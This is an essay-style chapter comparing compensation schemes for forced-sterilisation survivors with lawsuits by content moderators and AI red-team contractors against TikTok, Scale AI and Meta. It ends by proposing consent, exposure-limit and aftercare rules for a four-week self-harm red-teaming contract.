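Lawsuits were difficult partly because a court decides whether a particular doctor wronged a particular patient, and the doctor usually had her signature on a consent form. A government can instead decide that a whole class of operations was wrong and pay everyone who had one, without requiring each patient to prove a case against her surgeon.

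### Paying sterilisation survivors

North Carolina, Virginia, California, Sweden, the Czech Republic and Japan have set up compensation schemes for survivors of forced sterilisation, decades after most of the operations. Survivors apply, officials check their claims, and those whose claims are accepted receive a payment. They don't have to prove negligence or put a monetary value on the children they never had.

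Such schemes often fail people because records have gone missing. A doctor may be able to confirm that a woman's tubes were tied, but not whether she agreed to it. If the hospital has thrown away her file, an official who insists on documents will reject her claim because of something the hospital did. Even a complete file can count against her. Georgina Hernandez's file contained a form she had signed believing it was for her caesarean. Officials could instead accept a consistent account from a woman who gave birth at a hospital known for sterilising women without their consent. They would sometimes pay someone who had agreed, but that seems a smaller wrong than turning away someone who hadn't.

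Some survivors also die before anyone pays them. A woman sterilised at 20 in 1930 would have turned 90 in 2000. If her claim ends when she dies, the government saves money by delaying. Letting her family collect the payment wouldn't help her, but it would remove the incentive to delay.

Eligibility can be too narrow as well. A scheme that covers only operations ordered under a eugenic law would pay someone in Carrie Buck's position but turn away someone in Dolores Madrigal's, because nobody ordered Mrs Madrigal's operation and staff instead got her signature during labour. Officials can check for an order quickly, which helps when applicants are old, but whether an order exists has little to do with whether a woman was wronged.

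The twenty-year time limit for suing the state had often run out long before Japanese survivors went to court. In July 2024 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the eugenic law had been unconstitutional and that the state could not use the time limit to avoid paying compensation.

In 2025 Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, apologised to Greenlandic women and girls whom doctors had fitted with contraceptive coils without their consent, many of them in the 1960s and 1970s. Unlike sterilisation, a coil can be removed by a doctor, but a girl who doesn't know she has one can't ask for that and may spend years wondering why she isn't pregnant.

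### Moderators sue Facebook and TikTok

No government has set up a comparable scheme for people whose work exposed them to harmful content, so they have had to sue. In 2020 Facebook settled a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of a whole group, by moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. A settlement doesn't decide who was at fault, so it does not bind judges in later cases. Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Prevails in Case Alleging Content Moderator Trauma* (2021) reports that in May 2021 a federal judge in Florida threw out claims by nearly two dozen former moderators who said that Facebook and their employer, Cognizant, had concealed the risk of trauma.

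Reece Young and Ashley Velez brought the most informative lawsuit about who is responsible for such harm. They reviewed videos that TikTok users had reported, including scenes of bestiality, necrophilia and violence against children. Young worked for a staffing firm in Tennessee and Velez for Telus in Nevada. They sued TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, but not their employers.

### When does a client answer for a contractor's workers?

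In California a company that hires a contractor is ordinarily not liable when the contractor's workers get hurt. If a roofer falls while repairing a shop, he would ordinarily seek compensation from the roofing firm, because it chose the ladders and is supposed to know how to use them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion to Dismiss* (2023) explains two exceptions. The hiring company can be liable if it keeps control over part of the work and uses that control in a way that contributes to the injury. It can also be liable for supplying unsafe equipment.

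Young and Velez argued that both exceptions applied. They said their employers did "little more than issue paychecks". TikTok supplied the training materials and required moderators to use its software, which flagged breaks of even a couple of minutes. Some moderators watched thousands of videos a day and had to meet accuracy targets of up to 95 per cent. The software sorted videos into queues, some of which were supposed to be free of graphic material, but Young and Velez alleged that graphic videos turned up there anyway, so moderators who switched queues for relief might not get any.

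ByteDance replied that the moderators could not show it had stopped their employers from adding safety measures, Courthouse News Service reported. Judge Vince Chhabria was unconvinced, because Telus could offer counselling but presumably could not change TikTok's software to blur the pictures, mute the sound or sort the queues properly. He thought a client that blocked the obvious precautions was unlikely to escape liability because its contractor was free to offer therapy afterwards.

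The judge also rejected TikTok's argument that these exceptions require a physical injury. The judge considered instead whether TikTok owed the moderators a duty of care, which depends partly on whether it could foresee the harm. People who watch such videos all day are foreseeably at risk, and TikTok had not explained why it owed them no such duty.

The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he had to assume the allegations were true. He also applied California law to two people who had worked elsewhere, because neither side had asked for another state's law. The ruling is therefore a limited guide to what would happen in another state, such as Texas.

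The same reasoning could apply to AI developers. Suppose a developer gives the contractor on the self-harm project an interface with a two-hour clock that her platform can't switch off. If the clock keeps her from taking a break, the developer has controlled part of the work and may be liable for the resulting harm. A developer that only checks the finished conversations and rejects the bad ones is much less likely to be liable, since a client may inspect work and suggest changes without becoming responsible for how the contractor does it.

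This gives clients an incentive to stay out of decisions about working conditions, because a developer that is less involved is harder to sue, even if it knows that the platform is neglecting people. Developers may also become wary of promising protection. According to the complaint, TikTok had told moderators they could opt out of child sexual abuse material, and the judge treated the alleged failure to let them do so as a further ground for liability.

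### How an arbitration agreement ended a court case

Arbitration means taking a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court. When Velez joined Telus in 2021, she had to sign a standard contract agreeing to arbitrate almost any claim against the company. TikTok was not a party to the contract or mentioned in it, but in October 2023 Judge Chhabria let TikTok use it to compel arbitration (*Order Granting Motion to Compel Arbitration*, 2023).

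TikTok first argued that an arbitrator should decide whether the agreement applied to it. The judge thought this absurd, because it would let a stranger who attacked Velez after her shift force her into arbitration over whether he could rely on her contract with Telus.

But TikTok won on a second argument, equitable estoppel. Under Nevada law, a company that did not sign an arbitration agreement can sometimes enforce it if the lawsuit accuses the company of acting together with one that did sign. Velez said that TikTok set the targets and that moderators who missed them lost pay or promotions. Only Telus could have docked her pay. She could have sued Telus over much the same facts but would have had to arbitrate, so the judge would not let her avoid arbitration by suing only TikTok.

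In May, TikTok's control over her working conditions was the reason it might owe her something, but by October it was also the reason TikTok could take her out of court. A worker in her position has to show that the client was closely involved in her job, and the better she shows this, the stronger the client's claim to use her employer's contract.

The judge wrote that fairness required Velez to arbitrate with TikTok "even though she didn't agree in advance". She also objected that she had to accept Telus's terms as they stood or lose the job, but courts in Nevada do not strike down a contract for that reason alone. Consent to sterilisation given under such terms would be worthless, but the terms are normal in commerce, and people who red-team or label data may sign away their right to go to court before they have seen any of the work.

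Courthouse News Service's *TikTok wins bid to force arbitration in class action over workplace harms* reported that Velez had to arbitrate with Telus, but the judge sent her claims against TikTok to arbitration as well. She could still pursue those claims, and TikTok accepted that she could not be charged more than she would have paid in court. An arbitrator might have treated her well, but arbitration is usually private, so other moderators would have learned little from it.

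Young had no such agreement, so his case stayed in court. He settled with TikTok in August 2025 on unspecified terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Settles Mental Harm Lawsuit From Content Moderator* (2025). After about three years of litigation, no court had decided whether TikTok had been negligent.

### *Schuster v. Scale AI*

*Schuster v. Scale AI* concerns work closer to red-teaming. Contract workers filed it in the same federal court on 17 January 2025 against Scale AI and two related companies, Smart Ecosystem and Outlier AI. Morgante (2025), in *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*, reports that the workers' projects were for clients including Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The workers say the companies didn't tell them how disturbing the material would be, ignored requests for support and retaliated against people who complained.

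Workers allege that some tasks required them to create disturbing material as well as view it. They had to enter text about suicide, child sexual assault and violence into AI models and monitor the results. According to Epstein Becker Green, this sometimes meant hours of conversation in which the model kept generating follow-up questions about a disturbing scenario, so the worker had to keep paying attention. The workers say they developed PTSD, depression and anxiety. They also claim moral injury and "institutional betrayal", the further harm of being let down by an organisation that should have helped.

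Their main claim is negligence. They have to show that Scale owed them a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this caused their illnesses. They also claim that Scale broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which Young and Velez could not use because they worked and were injured in other states.

Scale usually answers that it warns contributors in advance and lets them leave a project. If this is true, it would weaken the claim that nobody warned them. It would not fully answer the claim of negligence, because a company that gives an honest warning can still set unsafe hours. But Scale could reply that a worker who knew about the material and could leave without penalty chose to continue. The case may therefore depend on how specific the warnings were and what happened to people who left.

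Causation may be harder to prove. A worker may have been depressed before she joined, and a platform that never assessed her has no record of whether she was. Because the workers sued Scale, they have the difficult task of showing that it owed a duty to people it calls independent contractors, but they do not have to prove that Alphabet or Meta controlled the work.

In an undated article, Epstein Becker Green treats the lawsuit as pending and mentions no ruling on whether Scale was negligent. The firm thinks a win for the workers could lead to fuller warnings and better mental health support across the industry.

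### Scale's $12.5 million settlement

Scale has agreed to pay some of its workers, but for a different reason. The main question in the lawsuit that Steve McKinney brought in December 2024 was whether Scale had wrongly treated its contributors as independent contractors. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that she is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business of her own. The second condition looks especially hard for Scale to prove, because contributors produce training data, which Scale sells.

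The two sides settled for $12.5 million, and Scale denied liability. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, reports that a court has given preliminary approval. The money is for people who worked as contributors while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. If 10,000 people shared it equally, each would get $1,250 before legal fees.

Two people who worked the same unpaid hours would have the same wage claim, even if one wrote cake recipes for a chatbot and the other wrote suicide notes. The settlement is not a finding that Scale harmed anyone's mental health, and a contributor in Ohio gets nothing from it, however ill she is.

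Still, whether a worker is an employee or a contractor matters if she falls ill. Employees in California can claim workers' compensation, including medical treatment, for a disabling emotional injury without proving that anyone was at fault. In return, they usually cannot sue their employer for negligence. An independent contractor is not covered, but she may be able to sue. For a red-teamer who needs a therapist next week, employee status would probably be worth more than the chance of winning in court in three years. Scale settled, so the case did not decide whether red-teamers like her are employees or contractors.

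Other claims over pay and status continue. The Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* describes a similar lawsuit that the firm brought against Surge AI, another data company, in May 2025. Workers cannot count on regulators to pursue such claims for them. Gazetteer SF reports that the federal Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale in May 2025.

### The cases in Kenya

In Nairobi, former moderators want to hold both Meta and Sama, the contractor that hired them, responsible for their treatment. Meta has argued that it never employed them. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that they could sue Meta in Kenyan courts, but the ruling settled only where the case could be heard. According to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026), published on 17 November, it was still undecided whether Meta could step back from responsibility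 for their welfare.

Thirty former moderators have brought a newer claim for 3.6 billion shillings. In *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, Muthoni describes allegations by a worker known as MAE, who accuses Meta and Samasource Kenya, Sama's local company, of abuse, intimidation and dismissing anyone who stepped out of line. Split equally, the claim comes to 120 million shillings each, or about $900,000 at 130 shillings to the dollar, though the amount claimed is little guide to what a court would award.

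In *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*, Nabiswa reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for what they call exploitative conditions. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organisation, wants compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It argues that workers now have to seek redress from a contractor and cannot hold the company that benefits accountable.

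Kenya's government may be reluctant to help. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. The article is about a separate lawsuit over claims that Facebook's algorithms spread hatred during the war in Tigray, but the same interest in jobs could affect how Kenya treats moderators. A worker there might reasonably worry that a large award would send the work to another country, since a firm can move moderation much more easily than a hospital can move its patients.

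In Spain, a union has also sued contractor and client together, in this case Telus and Meta, over the layoffs in Barcelona, which it called retaliation against workers who had exercised their rights. More than half of those laid off had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination, The Straits Times reports. The union's case is about jobs and pay, so even a complete victory would not establish that the work had made anyone ill.

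### Proof and time limits

A sterilised woman can usually show what happened to her body, but may have no good evidence that she refused. A red-teamer with PTSD has nearly the opposite problem. Her platform probably has a record of every prompt she wrote and every reply she read, but she can't easily prove that those conversations made her ill.

A platform could make this fairer by keeping records of what she saw and giving her a copy if she falls ill, with anything dangerous removed. Otherwise she may have to rely on memory in a dispute with a company that has the full record. A health check before she starts would also help to show what had changed, but the results would need to go to an outside clinician rather than the platform, which could use them to turn her away.

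Time limits also suit claims for wages better than claims for illness. Clarkson Law Firm says Californians generally have three years to claim unpaid wages and up to four for unfair business practices. The period that Scale's settlement covers begins exactly four years before McKinney sued. Such limits are reasonable enough for wages, since a worker can see from her first payment that she has been underpaid. But someone may take years to connect her insomnia with a job she has left, just as some sterilised women took years to learn why they could not conceive. The time limit on her claim should start when she could reasonably have made the connection.

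### Who pays, and for what?

Taxpayers fund the compensation schemes for sterilisation, including people born long after the operations. This is partly fair, because governments passed the eugenic laws or paid for the surgery, but the doctors who ignored a refusal pay nothing. With AI testing, the companies that benefited usually still exist. The platform and the developer could both contribute to a fund when the work begins, so that a worker would not have to prove which of them controlled her time on the task before she could get help.

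Money also works differently as a remedy in the two cases. No payment can give a sterilised woman back the years in which she might have had children, but a lump sum at least lets her decide how to use it. A red-teamer may recover if she gets good treatment soon, so a cheque three years later is a poor substitute. If her health cover ends when she leaves the project, she loses it just when she is likely to need it. Treatment should therefore continue after the work ends, whether or not she has agreed to settle.

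The sterilisation record is furthest ahead of the technology industry's in public acknowledgement. Denmark has apologised, and New York took down Sims's statue, although neither act did much for anyone's health. Settlements with technology companies tend to contain nothing similar. Scale denied liability, and TikTok did not disclose the terms of its settlement with Young. Companies have a reason not to apologise, since an apology in one case could become evidence in the next, but they could still publish what they had found and changed. TikTok, for instance, could have said whether graphic videos got into the queues that were supposed to be free of them, which no court had decided when Young's lawsuit ended.

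## Is consent the right protection, and what would a good procedure look like?

One reason to doubt that consent is the right protection for this work is that a contractor can hear an honest warning, agree freely and still develop PTSD. Another is that the history behind consent, of slavery and forced surgery, may seem too terrible to compare with desk work.

### Does the comparison belittle slavery?

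Sims operated on Anarcha about thirty times, and the law gave her no way to refuse, while a contractor who types messages to a chatbot for $22 an hour can stop working. Mentioning both in one argument can seem to minimise what happened to Anarcha, or to use its horror in a dispute about working conditions.

This objection doesn't defeat the comparison, which is about how consent fails rather than how bad the two wrongs are. Mrs Relf marked a form that she thought was for injections, and moderators in Barcelona say their jobs were misdescribed when they took them. Mrs Walker feared losing her welfare benefits if she refused, and some data workers fear losing other tasks if they refuse. Similarly, someone studying forgery can learn from a forged signature that costs the victim five dollars and one that costs the victim a house, without thinking the two equally serious.

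The objection is still a useful warning, because a campaigner who called the self-harm project slavery would be making this mistake. Anarcha's case is also a poor guide to designing a procedure, since no form or waiting period could have helped her while another person owned her. We can learn more about procedure from the women who signed forms in the 1970s, because most of them had a legal right to refuse and doctors found ways around it. The comparison can also mislead in the opposite direction, since almost any desk job looks acceptable next to what Sims did. A platform can't defend its treatment of contractors by pointing out that they are free to leave.

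### Reducing a hazard that workers accept

The women who died in the Triangle Shirtwaist fire had agreed to work in that factory, but nobody proposed afterwards that seamstresses sign a fuller description of the fire risk. Similarly, an employer has to provide a roofer with a harness even if the roofer is willing to work without one.

The Australian state of Victoria now applies this principle to distressing content. Employers there have had specific duties to control risks to mental health since 1 December 2025, and WorkSafe Victoria's *New regulations make psychological health a priority* (2025) lists "exposure to traumatic events or content" among the hazards. An employer must remove the risk if that is reasonably practicable. WorkSafe Victoria's *Psychological health regulations frequently asked questions* explains that otherwise the employer must reduce the risk, for instance by redesigning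 the work or changing how managers run it. The employer can rely on information and training alone only if nothing else is practicable, and if it combines them with other measures, information and training must not be the main one. A warning is information, so an employer in Victoria who warned red-teamers and changed nothing else would probably be breaking the law. An employer must also consult independent contractors about safety matters that the employer controls.

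Safety specialists rank protective measures in a "hierarchy of controls". *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public health agency CDC, lists five levels, from most to least effective: remove the hazard, substitute something safer, isolate people from the hazard, limit their exposure, and give them protective gear. The first three work better because they depend less on what workers and supervisors do each day. WorkSafe Victoria thinks the traditional ranking suits psychological hazards less well than physical ones, but the ranking is still a good way to sort the protections a platform could offer.

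Some exposure serves no purpose, so a company can remove it. *The People Behind the Screens*, a report by the international union federation UNI Global Union, draws on a survey of 206 moderators and interviews with more than forty workers. According to the report, moderators at some companies who made a wrong decision had to watch the same disturbing material again until they got it right. A written explanation of the mistake could teach the rule without another viewing. A developer who already has good-quality conversations about self-harm from an earlier project may also not need new ones.

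When someone does have to do the work, a safer substitute may cover part of it. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, suggest using software to produce variations on prompts that experts have written. A red-teamer could then write one message from a suicidal user and have a program generate forty-nine variations. Automated testing also brings new risks, as the CDC warns substitutes can.

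Isolation means putting something between the worker and the hazard. For images, this could be a blur or a greyscale filter. For text, the interface could cover any passage that describes a method of self-harm until the contractor chooses to read it. But moderators told UNI Global Union that they often worked without blurring, because they couldn't label blurred images precisely and their performance scores fell. According to the CDC, the best controls of this kind need little action from the user and don't make the job harder. A blur filter does neither if workers have to keep switching it off to meet a target, so the platform would have to change the target too.

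Limiting exposure means shorter sessions, more breaks and rotation between tasks. Gauthier and colleagues, who studied moderators, recommend building such protections into red-teaming as well. UNI Global Union wants moderators to spend at most one hour a day, and five a week, on extreme material. It bases this on practice in emergency services and on moderators' reports, but no experiment has shown that one hour is safe and two are not. Rotation is easier to justify. One team leader gave all the sexually explicit material to the worker who seemed most skilled at handling it, so that worker never got a break from it.

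Equipping people comes last in this ranking. Pendse and colleagues compare mental health support to a firefighter's protective gear, but such gear works only when people use it correctly and consistently. One technique that Pendse and colleagues pass on, imagining putting on a raincoat before looking at traumatic footage, resembles the imagined bulletproof glass that did not reduce anxiety in McDonough's test. Counselling offers more than an imagined raincoat, but it mostly helps people after they have seen the material. Advance notice and wellness programmes, the safeguards that Scale AI's spokesman described, both belong near the bottom of the ranking.

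Consent still matters after a platform has done all this, because some risk will remain and the platform can't know that this contractor's brother killed himself. The platform should reduce the risk first and then ask her about what is left. If it asks first, it has less reason to reduce the risk, because it already has her agreement.

### When agreement becomes a waiver

For *Worker Discretion Advised*, researchers discussed warnings with 11 crowdworkers, 15 people who design tasks for them and three platform staff. One of the platform staff said asking workers to opt in to sensitive content "gives the company or the employer some cover", but also wanted platforms to offer more support.

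The researchers showed participants a sample sign-up question that asked whether they were willing to see sensitive content and warned that the platform could not fully guarantee to shield them from it. This wording protects the platform from blame whatever the worker answers, because even if she says no, she has been warned that she might see the material. One worker thought that answering "no" should stop the material from appearing.

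Even when workers are free to refuse harmful content, they can lose pay for doing so. Two moderators told UNI Global Union that they could switch off extreme content. They said that when they did, they often received few tasks or none, and the company treated them as inactive and did not pay them for that time.

A form like this can do the most damage after someone falls ill. A doctor who had sterilised a woman could produce her signature, and a platform could likewise produce a ticked box and argue that the contractor knew the risk and chose to continue. The form is less one-sided if the company must sign too, as the surgeon must under the sterilisation rules. A platform's form could commit a named manager to the limits on hours and the pay arrangements, and state that the contractor gives up no legal claim by signing.

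### Can software take over the exposure?

In automated red-teaming, one AI model attacks another, so fewer people have to write the attacks. According to Zhang, Suh and colleagues, the main arguments for it are that it saves time and money, lets companies test more systems, and spares people from distressing material.

The simulations in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* had no human participants, but the researchers still had to read the disturbing results. With human participants, an ethics committee might have asked who would see this material and what support they would get. Researchers don't usually count as subjects under research rules, so nobody has to ask those questions on their behalf.

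Automation can also concentrate the harm. Suppose ten red-teamers each read 100 replies a day, most of them harmless refusals. A company replaces them with software that collects 20,000 replies and passes the worst 200 to two reviewers. Each reviewer still reads 100 replies a day, but now all of them are vile, so these two people are worse off even though the other eight are better off.

Pendse and colleagues expect something like this to happen, because software may leave people with the strangest and most disturbing cases, but they offer no measurements. In content moderation, Zhang and colleagues think automation may have led companies to demand faster work from the remaining moderators without giving them more support. Software that wrongly flags harmless posts can also lengthen the queue. Both papers date from 2025, and AI models have improved so much since then that fewer of these judgements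 probably need a person now. Sparing eight people is a real gain, so a company should use software where it works well and spend part of the savings on protecting the other two.

### Protecting people by keeping them out

A platform could avoid many of these problems by barring anyone who seems likely to get hurt. One of the platform staff in *Worker Discretion Advised* described restricting self-harm tasks to experts, and suggested that someone who works in counter-terrorism would be better prepared. That is not obviously true of conversations about suicide. Someone who has been suicidal may notice that a reply that sounds kind would have made things worse, but a rule like this could exclude her.

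Kim and colleagues want the people who face a stereotype to help judge how AI models handle it, and they warn against taking a community's insight without protecting or recognising the people who supply it. They turned away applicants with signs of trauma, which was a sensible precaution for a single session, but an employer that can offer shorter hours and long-term support has less reason to do so.

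Sympathy can have the same effect as a ban. Zhang and colleagues argue that presenting moderators mainly as victims encouraged companies to automate their work instead of improving their conditions. Those conditions were often dreadful, and campaigners were right to publicise them. But a moderator who has spent years learning to recognise terrorist propaganda may want to keep the job, with better hours.

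Workers do not all want the same protection. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, some preferred to read each warning and decide for themselves, because a filter might leave them with fewer tasks. Another was willing to lose tasks to protect their mental health. People can also misjudge what they can bear. One worker had to see a violent fight in a task before realising that they never wanted to see anyone get injured. A short trial would let people learn their limits more gently, without a manager deciding for them.

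For the self-harm project, a contractor who has attempted suicide in the past should be offered a private conversation with an outside clinician, and then decide for herself whether to take the work. If she is suicidal now, the clinician should be able to tell the platform that she can't start yet, without giving a reason. This overrides her choice, but the danger is immediate and the work can wait. The platform should offer her other work at the same rate in the meantime, or she will have a reason to hide how she feels.

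### The 1978 rules applied to a four-week contract

Suppose the platform now offers the contractor four weeks on the self-harm project. She would write messages in the role of a suicidal user and judge the chatbot's replies, all in text. The procedure below is a proposal reasoned from the evidence, not an existing standard. Its numbers are judgements that better research could change.

Most of the clauses come from the 1978 rules described earlier. The Medicaid version, *§ 441.257 Informed consent* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also lets the patient have a witness of her choice present when she consents.

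| Clause for sterilisation | Decision for the contract | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is at least 21. | Alter: at least 18. | She can stop this work, but sterilisation is permanent. |
| The patient is mentally competent. | Keep, but presume competence. | A history of depression doesn't stop her from understanding the job. |
| No one sterilises a prisoner or a person staying in a mental hospital. | Keep. | A prisoner may fear the consequences of refusing, and a psychiatric patient may be especially vulnerable to this material. |
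| At least 30 days pass between consent and surgery. | Alter: a paid half-hour trial, then two nights to decide. | Thirty days is longer than the contract, and trying the work teaches her more than waiting does. |
| Premature birth or emergency surgery can shorten the wait. | Drop. | A developer chooses its release date, so a deadline is not an emergency. |
| Consent expires after 180 days. | Alter: after two weeks, or at once if the work changes. | Her reaction to the material may change quickly. |
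| Staff explain the operation, its risks and benefits and the alternatives aloud, and say that it is irreversible. | Keep the explanation, but replace the last part with a statement that the risk of lasting illness is unknown. | Nobody can honestly give her a figure. |
| An interpreter helps a patient who needs one. | Keep. | Her English may be good enough for the tasks but not for the contract. |
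| The patient may bring a witness. | Keep. | A colleague or union representative may ask what she is afraid to ask. |
| No one takes consent during labour, around an abortion, or while drink or drugs affect the patient. | Alter: keep the part about drink and drugs, and add distressing sessions and account suspensions. | She might say yes only to end the pressure. |
| Refusing costs the patient no benefits. | Keep, at the top of the form: "If you say no, your ordinary tasks and pay will stay the same." | Fear of losing other work is what makes refusing hard. |
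| The person who takes consent and the surgeon both sign. | Keep: the person who explains the work and the project manager sign. | This puts the company's promises on record. |
| A husband's agreement is not required. | Keep the principle: nobody else can agree for her. | An outsourcing firm might otherwise volunteer its whole staff. |
| Surgeons may not remove a womb solely to sterilise. | Drop. | The duty to reduce hazards already rules out needlessly harmful methods. |

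The change to the waiting period is the hardest to get right. After the trial, the contractor would have two nights to find out whether she keeps thinking about the conversations when she is trying to sleep. The platform would hold her place so that she had no reason to hurry, and would keep sending her ordinary tasks.

A worker who has started a trial may feel that she has already agreed to the job, so the platform should treat silence as a no. Before her first full session, someone should briefly repeat the main facts and remind her that she can still refuse, as surgeons must do shortly before a sterilisation.

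The pause also helps with the temptation of higher pay. Several workers in *Worker Discretion Advised* suggested rates of $30 to $50 an hour for sensitive tasks, but some task designers feared that higher pay would tempt people to ignore the warnings. One designer proposed not publicising the extra money. But the contractor can't judge an offer without knowing what it pays, and two nights to think would deal with the temptation better than secrecy.

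### What surgery did not need

Sterilisation is usually a single operation, but the contractor would return to the same subject twenty times in four weeks, so she needs a daily limit on exposure. The contract could allow two hours a day on the project, with no more than one spent on conversations that discuss methods in detail. This keeps to UNI Global Union's limit for the worst material. The software should end each session automatically, since people who are absorbed or short of money may not stop on their own. She should have no target for the number of harmful replies she obtains.

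The limit also affects her income. If she works 29 hours a week, the median in the American survey, she earns $220 from ten hours on the project and $285 from nineteen hours of ordinary tasks. The total of $505 is only $70 more than she would earn from ordinary tasks alone. If the platform stopped giving her ordinary tasks, she would lose far more than the project adds, so the promise about those tasks has to apply while she is on the project as well as when she refuses it.

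Each session should end with fifteen paid minutes for de-roling, the actors' term for deliberately leaving a character behind. Pendse and colleagues, who take the idea from theatre, suggest using a separate computer profile or alias for red-teaming, so that logging out marks the end of the role. This still needs testing with red-teamers, but it is cheap and unlikely to do harm.

After two weeks, someone other than her project manager should ask whether she wants to continue, because a manager who would have to replace her has a reason to hope she says yes. One worker in *Worker Discretion Advised* said they had got used to this kind of material. Getting used to it is not always a good sign, so the conversation should also cover her sleep and her life outside work.

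UNI Global Union wants companies to provide psychological support for at least 24 months after a moderator's contract ends, because symptoms can appear late. An outside service could offer the contractor counselling for that long, and contact her after one month, three months and a year unless she asks it not to. Most people would probably use little of this support, and those who needed it might have no other way to pay for treatment. These are reasons to offer it even if a platform thinks two years is excessive for four weeks of work.

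The developer should also tell the contractor what it changed because of her work. The moderators Pendse and colleagues describe felt best about the job when they knew it had helped someone, but they seldom found out. If the contractor learns that the chatbot now responds better to people in danger, she may find it easier to live with having written those messages.

This procedure may cost less than a company would expect. Forty hours of work on the project at $22 an hour cost $880. The explanation, the trial, the check after two weeks and a closing conversation might take two hours together, and the quarter-hour after each session would add another five. Paying for those seven hours would add $154, or 17.5 per cent, excluding any counselling.

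Someone outside the platform's management should check that it keeps its promises. UNI Global Union proposes safety committees elected by workers, which could do this if they included contractors. GAO's auditors read the forms but did not talk to people. A committee should do both, calling some of the contractors, including those who turned the project down, to ask what happened to their ordinary tasks afterwards.
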